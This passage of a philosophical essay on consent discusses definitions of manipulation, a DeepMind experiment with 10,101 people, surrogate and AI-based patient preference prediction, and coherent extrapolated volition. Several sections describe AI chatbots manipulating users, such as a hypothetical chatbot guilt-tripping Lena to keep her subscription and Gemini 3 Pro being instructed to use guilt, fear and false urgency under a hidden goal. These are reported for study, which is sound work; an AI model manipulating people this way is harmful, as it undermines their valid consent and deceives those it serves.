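| Incentive | A maths program gets reward for correcting pupils' beliefs | An untrained system produces a manipulative message by chance |
| Intent | The maths program plans which exercise will correct a mistake | A chatbot copies a guilt trip from a novel without planning anything |
| Covertness | Pupils do not know how the program orders their exercises | Lena's chatbot explains its guilt trip |
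| Harm | An app openly recommends a good trail, and the hiker breaks a leg | A chatbot uses subliminal messages to help people stop smoking |

The maths program and the untrained system come from Carroll and colleagues. They would probably reject the counterexample about Lena, because they think manipulation likely has to be covert. In their view, a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. But they describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Lena could have cancelled. If her payment counts as assent, the guilt trip was persuasion, which seems too generous a description of what the chatbot did.

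The reply that Lena gave in without "meaningfully" assenting assumes the difference between giving in and genuinely agreeing, which an account of manipulation was supposed to explain. Defining valid consent as consent without manipulation would be circular if manipulation were defined as influence without meaningful assent.

The stop-smoking case is also open to dispute, since some people would say that bypassing someone's reasoning harms her even if she becomes healthier. On that view, harm is still a necessary condition, because the loss of autonomy counts as a harm. The EU's condition instead requires significant harm from the decision that the person then makes.

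### Whether manipulation requires intention

Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent for manipulation and with leaving it out. If intent isn't required, a system trying random actions in training might happen to do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and this would count as manipulation although it seems accidental. Requiring intent means finding a way to measure it. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects nothing else to work better. This is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers can't easily tell what the model expects or values.

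A more practical test, like the earlier one for the clinic's motive, is to remove what the behaviour gains and see whether it changes. Suppose researchers trained Lena's chatbot in a setting where guilt no longer makes users stay. If the guilt trips disappeared, the chatbot had probably been using them to keep subscribers. If they continued, it might be imitating people who write that way.

Other definitions of manipulation require less. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. Kenton and colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues discuss, leave out intent and ask whether the person's response benefits the AI, and whether the influence bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or involved repercussions.

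The European Commission does not require any human to intend the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they get better ratings from people. But the Commission excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

Leaving out intention seems right when judging whether consent is valid. Suppose one company designed Lena's guilt trip to keep subscribers, while another company's chatbot copied the same words from a novel. In both cases, Lena reads the same message, feels the same guilt and makes the same payment. The first company is more to blame, but it is hard to see why her agreement would be valid only in the second case. The case of the doctor who misread the insurer's letter in good faith raises the same problem for definitions based on lying.

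However, leaving out intention makes it harder to exclude ordinary emotional influence. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition might wrongly include a story that plays on people's emotions. Lena might also feel guilty because a friend truthfully says he will miss her. To distinguish the friend from the chatbot by their effect on Lena, we would have to say when guilt is an appropriate response and when it is a faulty mental state. A model of her beliefs and feelings could predict the guilt, but it could not be used to determine whether it was appropriate.

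### An experiment with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large test of how a language model influences people. The paper defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with transparent goals. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

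Nine studies involved 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

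After giving their view again, participants could act on it:

- **Public policy:** they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus on their strategy.
- **Health:** they compared two food supplements, and could ask to see an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial.

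The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers debriefed participants at the end.

Another language model checked the chatbot's messages in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of messages when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. But more cues did not reliably mean more influence, as the results for beliefs and choices show:

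| Domain | Chatbot compared with cards | Chatbot told to manipulate compared with the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more views and got more petition signatures, but not clearly more donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more views and got more people to stake their bonus | More people strengthened their existing view; otherwise no significant difference |
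| Health | The version told to manipulate got more people to switch sides; the other strengthened fewer existing views than the cards did | More people switched sides |

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In an exploratory analysis, conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move people towards the chatbot's side, while those that maligned other groups were more likely to change beliefs. These correlations do not show what effect such messages had, since the chatbot may, for example, have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

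### From group results to one agreement

The test measures manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages and changes in participants' beliefs and choices. A participant may have ignored a cue, and a cue such as an appeal to fear can be a fair warning about a real danger. Changes in beliefs and choices may be due to good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure of these changes "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of both persuasion and manipulation.

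The comparison with the cards has a further limit. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would donate after reading the cards, and 45 out of 100 after talking to the chatbot. The researchers report such differences as odds ratios, here (45/55) / (30/70), or about 1.9. If the chatbot put nobody off, 15 of its 45 donors gave because they had talked to it instead of reading the cards. A randomly chosen donor would then have this chance of being one of them:

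(0.45 − 0.30) / 0.45 = 1/3

The share would be higher if the chatbot also put some people off. It would be 100 per cent if all 30 people whom the cards would have persuaded refused the chatbot and 45 others agreed. The group results are therefore consistent with any share from a third of the donors to all of them, and they do not show which donors make up that share.

A donor who would have refused after reading the cards could still have given valid consent, because the chatbot may have told her something true and important. The cards also favoured one side, so her response to them would be a poor guide to what she would have decided with balanced information. A better experiment would give two groups the same facts from the same chatbot and add the manipulative cues for only one group. This would isolate the cues' average effect but would not identify whose consent they had invalidated.

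To check a single agreement, researchers could tell a participant which cues the chatbot had used and ask whether she still wanted to stake her bonus, before revealing that the funds were invented. If she said no, that would be some evidence that the cues had mattered, although she might just be annoyed. A yes would not rule out manipulation, since Lena knew about the guilt trip when she paid.

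## The unconscious patient: predicting what someone would have said

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, whereas researchers can tell a participant how a chatbot tried to influence her and ask whether she still agrees. On 30 June 1979, an ambulance took Georgette Malette, 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision that killed her husband. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed but undated card in Malette's purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness. It stated that she refused blood "under any circumstances", fully realised the implications, and had no objection to substitutes such as saline.

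David Shulman, the doctor on duty, gave her a substitute first. When her blood pressure fell sharply, he transfused her himself, although he knew about the card. About three hours later her daughter arrived and told him to stop, but he refused. Malette recovered and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

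### When doctors may presume consent

Without the card, Shulman could lawfully have given her blood. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot answer if waiting would endanger her life or health. Some lawyers say the patient has given implied consent. The Ontario Court of Appeal preferred to say that necessity excuses the doctor from getting consent. Either way, the law assumes the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help.

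This rule contains a belief condition on R. The doctor may go ahead only if he has no reason to believe that the patient would refuse, and the card gave Shulman such a reason. He replied that Malette might have left her faith, signed under pressure from family or friends, or not known the risks. He also argued that she might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The judges found no evidence for any of this. They added that being unable to advise a patient in an emergency does not entitle a doctor to set aside instructions written for emergencies.

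The trial judge went further and held that a refusal binds a doctor even if the patient does not understand the risks of refusing. The appeal judges left that question open. Whether a refusal is informed usually hardly matters, because a doctor needs valid consent to touch a patient, and an invalid refusal does not provide it. But in an emergency the law permits treatment unless there is reason to think the patient would refuse, so a refusal has to remove a permission the doctor would otherwise have. Shulman's argument about what Malette knew therefore had some force.

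### A formula for dispositional consent

Most patients have no such card. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual procedure, which underlies the law in many Western countries. Doctors follow the patient's advance instructions if there are any. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. If too little is known about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses what is best for her. A doctor might think a transfusion best for Malette, but substituted judgment would rule it out.

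Substituted judgment has two parts, according to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*: a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A causal model can help only with the counterfactual question. Let Y be 1 if the patient says yes, and let Y_c be the answer she would give under conditions c, in which she is competent and informed. Then:

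P(Y_c = 1 | e) = Σ_v P(v | e) × P(Y = 1 | v, do(c))

Here e is the evidence about the patient, and each v is a set of values she might have. The first factor is the probability that she has those values. The second is the probability that a patient with those values would say yes after an intervention that wakes and informs her. The intervention changes her competence and information but not her values. The formula assumes that the evidence affects the prediction only through what it shows about her values.

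Suppose a committed Jehovah's Witness would accept blood with a probability of 0.02, and anyone else with a probability of 0.95. If a doctor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an unknown patient is a committed Witness, the probability that she would accept is:

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

If he finds a card and becomes 95 per cent sure that she is one, it falls to:

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.07

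The formula still leaves much of the imagined conversation unspecified. The doctor might tell Malette only that she may die without blood, or he might also explain the risks of a transfusion. He might speak to her alone or with a church elder beside the bed. She might be calm, or in pain and terrified. If she were awake, she would presumably also learn that her husband was dead, which might change how much she wanted to live. To hold her values fixed, we would have to stipulate that this news doesn't change them, although in a real conversation it might.

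*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably.

Suppose a patient would accept treatment with probability 0.8 if a doctor asked her alone, but with probability 0.3 if her family were present. Weighting the two conversations equally gives 0.55, but nothing about the patient justifies equal weights. We could exclude conversations in which someone lies to her or pressures her, since we would not accept her actual consent there either. If her answer still varies among the remaining fair conversations, there may be no single fact about what she would have said. A doctor could also arrive at 0.55 because he did not know which of two firm views she held. Her friends might know which, but they could not settle the matter if her answer depended on how she was asked. In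 that case, the decision has to rest on something else, such as her best interests.

### How often relatives are right

Relatives have to answer the counterfactual question without a formula. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how accurately they do this. As the follow-up paper *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates independently guessed their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses.

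Surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy. Some individual studies are more encouraging. In one from 1997, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

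Accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would accept a treatment and 10 would refuse. A predictor that always answers "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time and wrong about every refuser. Compare it with one that identifies 8 of the 10 refusers but also mistakes 12 of the 90 accepters for refusers:

| Predictor | Correct predictions | Refusers treated against their wishes | Accepters left untreated |
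|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Looks for refusers | 86 | 2 | 12 |

The second predictor is less accurate. It spares eight more refusers from unwanted treatment but leaves 12 more people without treatment they would have wanted. It is better only if treating one refuser is more than one and a half times as bad as leaving one accepter untreated (12/8 = 1.5). If the treatment would save their lives, many people would prefer the first predictor. Choosing between the predictors requires a moral judgment about how bad each error is, which the formula does not provide.

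*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a similar result for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered an imaginary stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were 96 per cent accurate. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been 97.5 per cent accurate. Surrogates correctly predicted only one of the five refusals. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

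Some surrogates try to do what is good for the patient rather than predict what the patient would have said. In one US study, mainly of white, educated women, 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey of 5,965 people who advised imaginary surrogates. Even when the patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it for only 66.3 per cent of patients without dementia and 41.0 per cent of those with it. A better prediction would not change the mind of someone who already knows what the patient asked for and thinks it unwise.

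### Predicting preferences by computer

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use the results to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, gender, education and religious affiliation among the predictors. Such a system might have predicted Malette's refusal from her religion alone. But if most people in every group it distinguishes would accept a treatment, it will be most accurate if it predicts "yes" for everyone.

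Critics also object that survey-based prediction uses the wrong kind of evidence, because a patient's own reasons for refusing treatment rarely include how other people of her age and background answered a survey. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose further training a language model on material about the patient, such as her emails, health records and answers to questions about her values. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey-based predictor might predict that she would refuse further tube feeding because most similar women would, while a personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

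*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that doctors do not need the model if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, and that without such evidence the model relies on correlations across the population. This seems to overlook that the evidence may be scattered over thousands of messages that nobody has time to read during an emergency. But no one has yet shown that someone's messages about work and holidays reveal much about whether she would want a feeding tube.

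In early tests, the accuracy of predictors has been close to that of relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes predictors, not language models, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. They predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, better than the participants' partners. That figure does not show how many of the refusals they predicted correctly.

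Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, and the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype based on a language model. That system is also meant to help people think through their choices, so some of the agreement could reflect its influence on them.

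A language model's own tendencies may also affect its prediction. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four models clinical cases and added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more to them than length of life. The models differed in how aggressively they recommended treatment by default, and the patient's statements had only a limited effect on their recommendations. The study tested treatment recommendations rather than predictions of what a patient would say, but a model with the same weakness in prediction would attribute its own defaults to the patient.

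None of these tests checked a prediction against what an unconscious patient would have said. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why that is so hard in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The patient may have left no record of her view, she cannot confirm it now, and she may die. If she recovers, the experience may have changed what she wants. They recommend comparing predictors on the stated preferences of competent people, ideally including some who are about to lose capacity. This can show which method better predicts answers to hypothetical questions, but people may choose differently when the situation is real.

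### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Even if we could predict perfectly what a patient would have said, we would still need a reason to act on the prediction. Enoch argues that whether we have one depends on why we wanted consent, and distinguishes two reasons for wanting it, both of which people describe as respect for autonomy.

One is sovereignty, or having the final say over something. Enoch imagines a father whose daughter will not pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect a decision that is his to make. She could not defend her refusal by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

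The other reason is non-alienation, which concerns whether people can live in accordance with their deep commitments. Enoch compares patients who need a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses blood on religious grounds and identifies with her faith. Another would refuse because he is afraid of needles, but he regards the fear as alien to him and would like to be rid of it. If both are unconscious, Enoch thinks transfusing the patient who fears needles is permissible, but transfusing the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic.

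| Unconscious patient | Answer if awake | Reason for the answer | Enoch's view of the transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | Yes | Wants to live | Permissible |
| Anxious patient | No | A fear he does not identify with | Permissible |
| Christian Scientist | No | A faith she identifies with | More problematic, perhaps impermissible |
| Weak-willed Christian Scientist | Yes | Fear of death overcomes his faith | Unclear |

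The formula predicts "no" for both the anxious patient and the Christian Scientist, so it does not distinguish them. To match Enoch's view, we would also have to set the anxious patient's fear to zero. This goes beyond correcting his information, but it relies on his own attitude to his fear rather than someone else's idea of a better person. Enoch argues that asking what he would want if he were fully rational would not work, because we can suppose that both patients would then drop their objections, and the difference between them would remain.

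A doctor could misuse this view to dismiss any inconvenient refusal as superficial. Shulman might have said that Malette's wish to live was deep and that her refusal came from fear of what her church would think. Enoch accepts that we may not want the state to judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep. The Ontario judges avoided this problem by treating the fact that Malette carried the card as evidence of her continuing resolve.

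Identifying with a preference may not be enough either. Enoch later argued in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. If a community had unjustly punished a woman for every doubt until she wholeheartedly refused blood, a model would need the history of her values as well as the values themselves to determine whether her refusal was autonomous, but the formula takes those values as given.

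### Evidence of consent or a kind of consent?

One might object that an accurate prediction is only evidence about consent. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not quench anyone's thirst. Suppose a predictor is never wrong and a patient is awake. A surgeon who reads the predicted "yes" and operates without asking her has wronged her, because she had not agreed, even though she would have.

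Enoch accepts this objection where sovereignty is what matters. No prediction can make sex permissible when someone has refused it, and a dictatorship that happened to fit everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. But an unconscious patient who has left no instructions has made no decision that treatment could override. Whether the treatment fits her commitments still matters, and hypothetical consent can address that concern. The treatment must be urgent, because if she will wake in an hour and can safely wait, treating her now takes away a decision she could soon make herself.

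This also explains why Shulman could not rely on a prediction that Malette would have changed her mind. She had used her power to refuse before the accident, so her sovereignty was at stake, and even a correct prediction would not have cancelled her refusal.

Enoch's examples show that what a patient would have said can affect what others may do to her, but this may not make hypothetical consent a form of consent. A critic could say that only her commitments matter, and that the prediction is just evidence of them. Enoch replies that respecting her commitments is so close to respecting her hypothetical consent that it matters little which description we use. The weak-willed Christian Scientist suggests that the two can conflict, because he would have consented to a transfusion that his commitments count against. Enoch's reply seems enough to show that hypothetical consent matters, but not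 that the patient has exercised a power. On this reading, the formula estimates how strong one reason for treating her is, and a doctor who acts on a high estimate may still treat someone who would have refused.

People can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance how others should predict their wishes. Some would not want anyone to search their social media posts, and others would rather let their family decide, even if relatives guess badly. Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft someone's advance instructions while she is still competent, for her to correct and approve. Her approval would be an actual decision, like Malette's signature on the card. If she approved the draft without reading it carefully, though, she would be in much the same position as Ben when he clicked "Agree".

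## Coherent extrapolated volition: what people would want if they knew more

To predict what an unconscious patient would have said, a doctor imagines her awake and informed, without changing her values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) goes much further, proposing that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

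In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B. As with the walker on the collapsing bridge, we only have to correct one belief.

In a harder example, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, which he thinks can never justify killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The plan would horrify that person, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This removes one of Fred's desires, as Enoch does with the fear of needles, and it relies on Fred's own view of who he should be. Because people grow up among others, the AI would also have to model how they influence one another.

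Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance he could not understand the result at all. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should extrapolate only a short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He also thinks they should accept Fred's answer if he still disagrees after hearing the argument.

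Yudkowsky would let an AI act on values that people cannot yet understand, but more cautiously when pushing people to do something than when stopping them. For example, if people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI could stop people from destroying cheesecake but should not push everyone to fill their lives with it. The same caution suits consent, where a doubtful "yes" should count for less than a doubtful "no".

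### Full information and a person's good

Philosophers had already proposed that informed desires determine what is good for someone. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends such "full-information" accounts against the charge that there is no good reason to use informed desires rather than actual ones. A person who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it, but if she would love the taste, eating it would benefit her.

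Peter Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not alienate her from it. On his view, something can be good for her even if she does not want it now, as long as her own motives would respond to it once she understood it. David Lewis required a person to be able to imagine accurately, but not to know every fact. The singer considering an operation would have to imagine vividly what living with a damaged voice is like, but would not need to know how the surgeon's instruments work.

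These accounts concern what benefits someone, not what she has permitted. A woman might want the suitor to kiss her hand if she were fully informed, but he would still need her actual permission. Yudkowsky's proposal covers moral wishes as well as self-interested ones, but it also doesn't establish what people have permitted. He doesn't claim that the result would have moral authority, or that everyone would have consented to it. He intends the extrapolation only as a starting point, from which humanity's volition could replace the system with something else.

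### What a program would need

Yudkowsky imagines a detailed model of each mind. The AI would work out what would happen if it added knowledge to that mind, let the person think for a year, or watched her opinions develop over fifty years. Let M_i be the model of person i, U the rule for improving it, R the step that reads off an answer, and C the rule for combining answers. For n people, the program computes:

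Result = C(R(U(M_1)), …, R(U(M_n)))

| Part | What it has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| M | Separate what a person believes from what she wants | Different combinations explain the same behaviour |
| U | Improve her knowledge, reasoning and character | Someone must choose the improvements and their order |
| R | Turn the improved model into an answer about an act | Different runs may give different answers |
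| C | Combine the answers of many people | Someone must decide how much each answer counts |

Demski's household robot already faced the difficulty in the first step, and unlimited data about behaviour would not remove it. When the singer refuses the operation, she may value her voice and reason well, or she may want to lose her voice and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Another problem is that a very detailed model of someone might itself be a sentient person. Yudkowsky hopes that cruder models would be enough to predict broad agreement among billions of people, but concedes that using them could bias the result.

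Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean that an extrapolation could turn out in several ways, and "muddle" to mean that a person's wishes conflict, as when she wants a banana only until she gets one. If there is too much of either, the AI should suspend the attempt, shut down safely or ask a programmer rather than guess.

In the 2004 proposal, a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so answers are not combined by simple majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining them, and later in the essay decides that these rules may not belong in the system's first version. A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes the aim as finding what has the most coherent support across humanity's possible "reflective equilibria", the settled views that people might reach by adjusting their principles and judgments to fit each other.

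Yudkowsky expects some agreement because better information would end many factual disputes, and because hatreds between groups would tend to cancel out while wishes for everyone's good would add up. A comment under Trott's forum post *Alignment* summarises Joe Carlsmith's reply that shared biology and culture do not guarantee agreement, since small differences between people's values might grow as the AI extrapolates them.

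Combining people's answers creates a problem for consent even if they mostly agree. The singer's consent releases the surgeon from a duty he owes to her, and nobody else's volition can do that. Yudkowsky admits that an extrapolated majority of 80 per cent might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He replies that a collective process could later give each individual a veto, whereas a process that began with individual vetoes could never remove them. As a safeguard, a "Last Judge" might inspect the outcome and stop it, but could not change it. The Last Judge's approval would be an actual decision, but only one person's.

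### Lives that no single self can compare

In the mid-1990s, several philosophers, including Sobel and Connie Rosati, doubted that one person could be fully informed about every life open to her. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way someone who has never kissed anyone would, so no one person could try every possible first kiss and then compare them.

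The program could give each life to a different copy of the person and ask each copy to rate hers. Suppose the copy who keeps her singing voice rates her life at 80, and the copy who loses it rates hers at 70. They may use the scale differently because of their different experiences, so someone still has to compare the ratings, and that judge has not lived both lives either. The program could instead have one person live every life and erase her memory between them so that she starts each one fresh, but she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them.

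This objection is most serious for a program that must rank every possible future. The singer only needs to compare two futures, and she may learn enough from a good conversation with people who have lost their voices. Lewis's requirement of accurate imagination seems to suit her decision better than a demand that she experience everything. Sobel considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, despite the earlier objection.

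### Learning the same things in a different order

Suppose Nora is deciding whether to let researchers use her medical records. The program has her read two true stories, one about a patient whose records leaked and one about a child whom research saved. Her attitude starts at 0, and a positive number means she would agree while a negative number means she would refuse. At full weight, the first story moves her by −2 and the second by +2, but she gives half weight to a story that conflicts with the view she already holds.

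| Order | After one story | After both stories | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, then cure | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Refuses |
| Cure, then leak | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Agrees |

Nora starts with the same values and ends with the same information in both cases, so "what she would want if she had read both stories" has no answer until someone picks the order. The comment under Trott's post collects similar objections, such as that a person's mood when she hears an argument can affect which arguments she later trusts.

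If Nora updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, the order in which she learned facts would make no difference. But there is no equally accepted rule for how a story should change what she cares about. We could remove her habit of discounting opposing stories, and she would then end at 0 in either order. That would work if the habit were a mistake, but Nora may think a person should not drop a commitment whenever she hears a moving story.

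Yudkowsky could reply that this is an example of spread, so the AI should try both orders, notice that the results differ, and leave the choice to Nora. This is a good answer when she is available, but we still have not learned from the extrapolation whether she would consent.

Other commenters on Trott's post accept the disagreement. One thinks many of the futures people might choose would be wonderful, so an AI could pick one at random. Another would extrapolate only moderately, perhaps to someone twice as intelligent who thinks for ten times as long, because the direction of change may be stable at first even if there is no final answer. These replies make sense if the goal is a good future, but they help less with permission, because choosing at random between a Nora who agrees and a Nora who refuses does not authorise anyone to use her records.

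### Which changes count as improvements

As before, the singer values no operation at 80, a successful one at 100 and a damaged voice at −400, and the risk of damage is 5 per cent. Suppose a program improves her character as well as her information. Each change in the table sounds like an improvement:

| Change, besides telling her about the risk | Value of a damaged voice | Value of operating | Answer |
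|---|---|---|---|
| None | −400 | 95 − 20 = 75 | Refuses |
| Make her calmer | −200 | 95 − 10 = 85 | Agrees |
| Make her imagination more vivid | −600 | 95 − 30 = 65 | Refuses |

Someone who wants her to have the operation could get the right answer by choosing calmness.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch questions whether people who think that desires determine value have any reason to improve those desires. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to track. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to fix it. Similarly, improving the singer's desires makes sense if there is already a fact about what is good for her, but then her desires only help us find that fact and do not determine it.

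Sobel replies that improving her information makes her desire respond to the option as it really is. An ice cream taster cleans her palate so that toothpaste doesn't affect the taste, even though there is no independent fact about which flavour she ought to prefer. This seems a convincing reason to tell the singer about the risk and help her imagine the result accurately, which may also calm her if her dread is exaggerated. But if her calm self and her passionate self still disagree when she knows exactly what living with a damaged voice would be like, more accurate information won't settle which of them to follow.

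Enoch concedes that this objection does not damage accounts that openly revise our ordinary idea of value, as Railton's and Lewis's do. Railton and Lewis could stipulate that calmness counts. But a surgeon could hardly defend an operation by citing a stipulation that the singer had never accepted.

The singer could choose the improvements herself, as Yudkowsky's definition partly allows by having the AI extrapolate people as they would wish it to. But her wishes may conflict, since she may want to be calmer and also fear losing her passion. We would need a reason to give her wishes about her character priority over her other wishes. Asking her improved self is no better, because she might approve of whatever character she ended up with, calm or passionate, even if it came from brainwashing.

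Yudkowsky tries to avoid this circle by starting with the person as she is now. The AI asks what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, extrapolates her towards that, and asks again, keeping track of how far she has moved from her present self. A programmer still has to choose the starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, as long as people would be happy living with the result.

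The post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* suggests a more modest role for an AI, which would supply accurate facts and valid inferences but let people change their own values. The AI would tell the singer about the risk and stop there. It would still have to choose which facts to mention first, and that order could matter a great deal to someone like Nora.

### A contract that nobody made

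Even if everyone agreed on how to improve a person, her improved self's agreement might not bind her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in 1973 to John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

In one of Dworkin's examples, a painting's owner would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. On Wednesday, nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

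Extrapolation seems to handle this case, since the owner would refuse if he knew more. But suppose that, with full information and after long reflection, he would gladly sell the painting for $10,000. A buyer who takes it from his wall and leaves the money has still taken it without permission, and idealizing the owner further would not change that, because he never agreed.

A defender of Rawls can reply that the imagined agreement was never meant to bind anyone as a promise does. It shows which principles people have reason to accept when they cannot tailor them to their own advantage. Similarly, if an informed owner would sell, the buyer has a good reason to make an offer. This reply preserves the thought experiment, but it turns hypothetical consent into evidence about what people have reason to do, much as Simmons thought. Those reasons may be enough to justify treating an unconscious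 patient, but the buyer can ask the painting's owner whether he wants to sell.

### Ways to idealize less

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *One-step hypothetical preferences* changes the person as little as possible. It asks how she would judge a situation after one short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. For a prompt h at time t, we can write the result as:

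F(h, t) = (S, S′, w)

In response to the prompt, she compares two situations, S and S′. She prefers S if w is positive, and the size of w shows how strong her preference is. In Armstrong's example, someone who values honesty hears gossip about a friend who has a false belief about who is sleeping with whom, and judges this worse than if the friend did not have that belief.

The AI would estimate her reactions to many prompts over a period such as a week, without using them. It would imagine each prompt as the first of that week, so that earlier prompts could not gradually reshape her. Some prompts would raise new questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this a minimum extrapolation because it estimates what she would think about a new problem, not what a cleverer version of her would think.

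This avoids feeding Nora a long sequence of stories, but one prompt about the leak might still make her refuse and one about the cure might make her agree. Armstrong expects such contradictions and thinks their pattern contains useful information. The method still needs a rule for resolving them. It also needs a list of fair prompts, because one short question can be enough to steer someone, as when the babysitter got the child to bed by asking about pyjamas.

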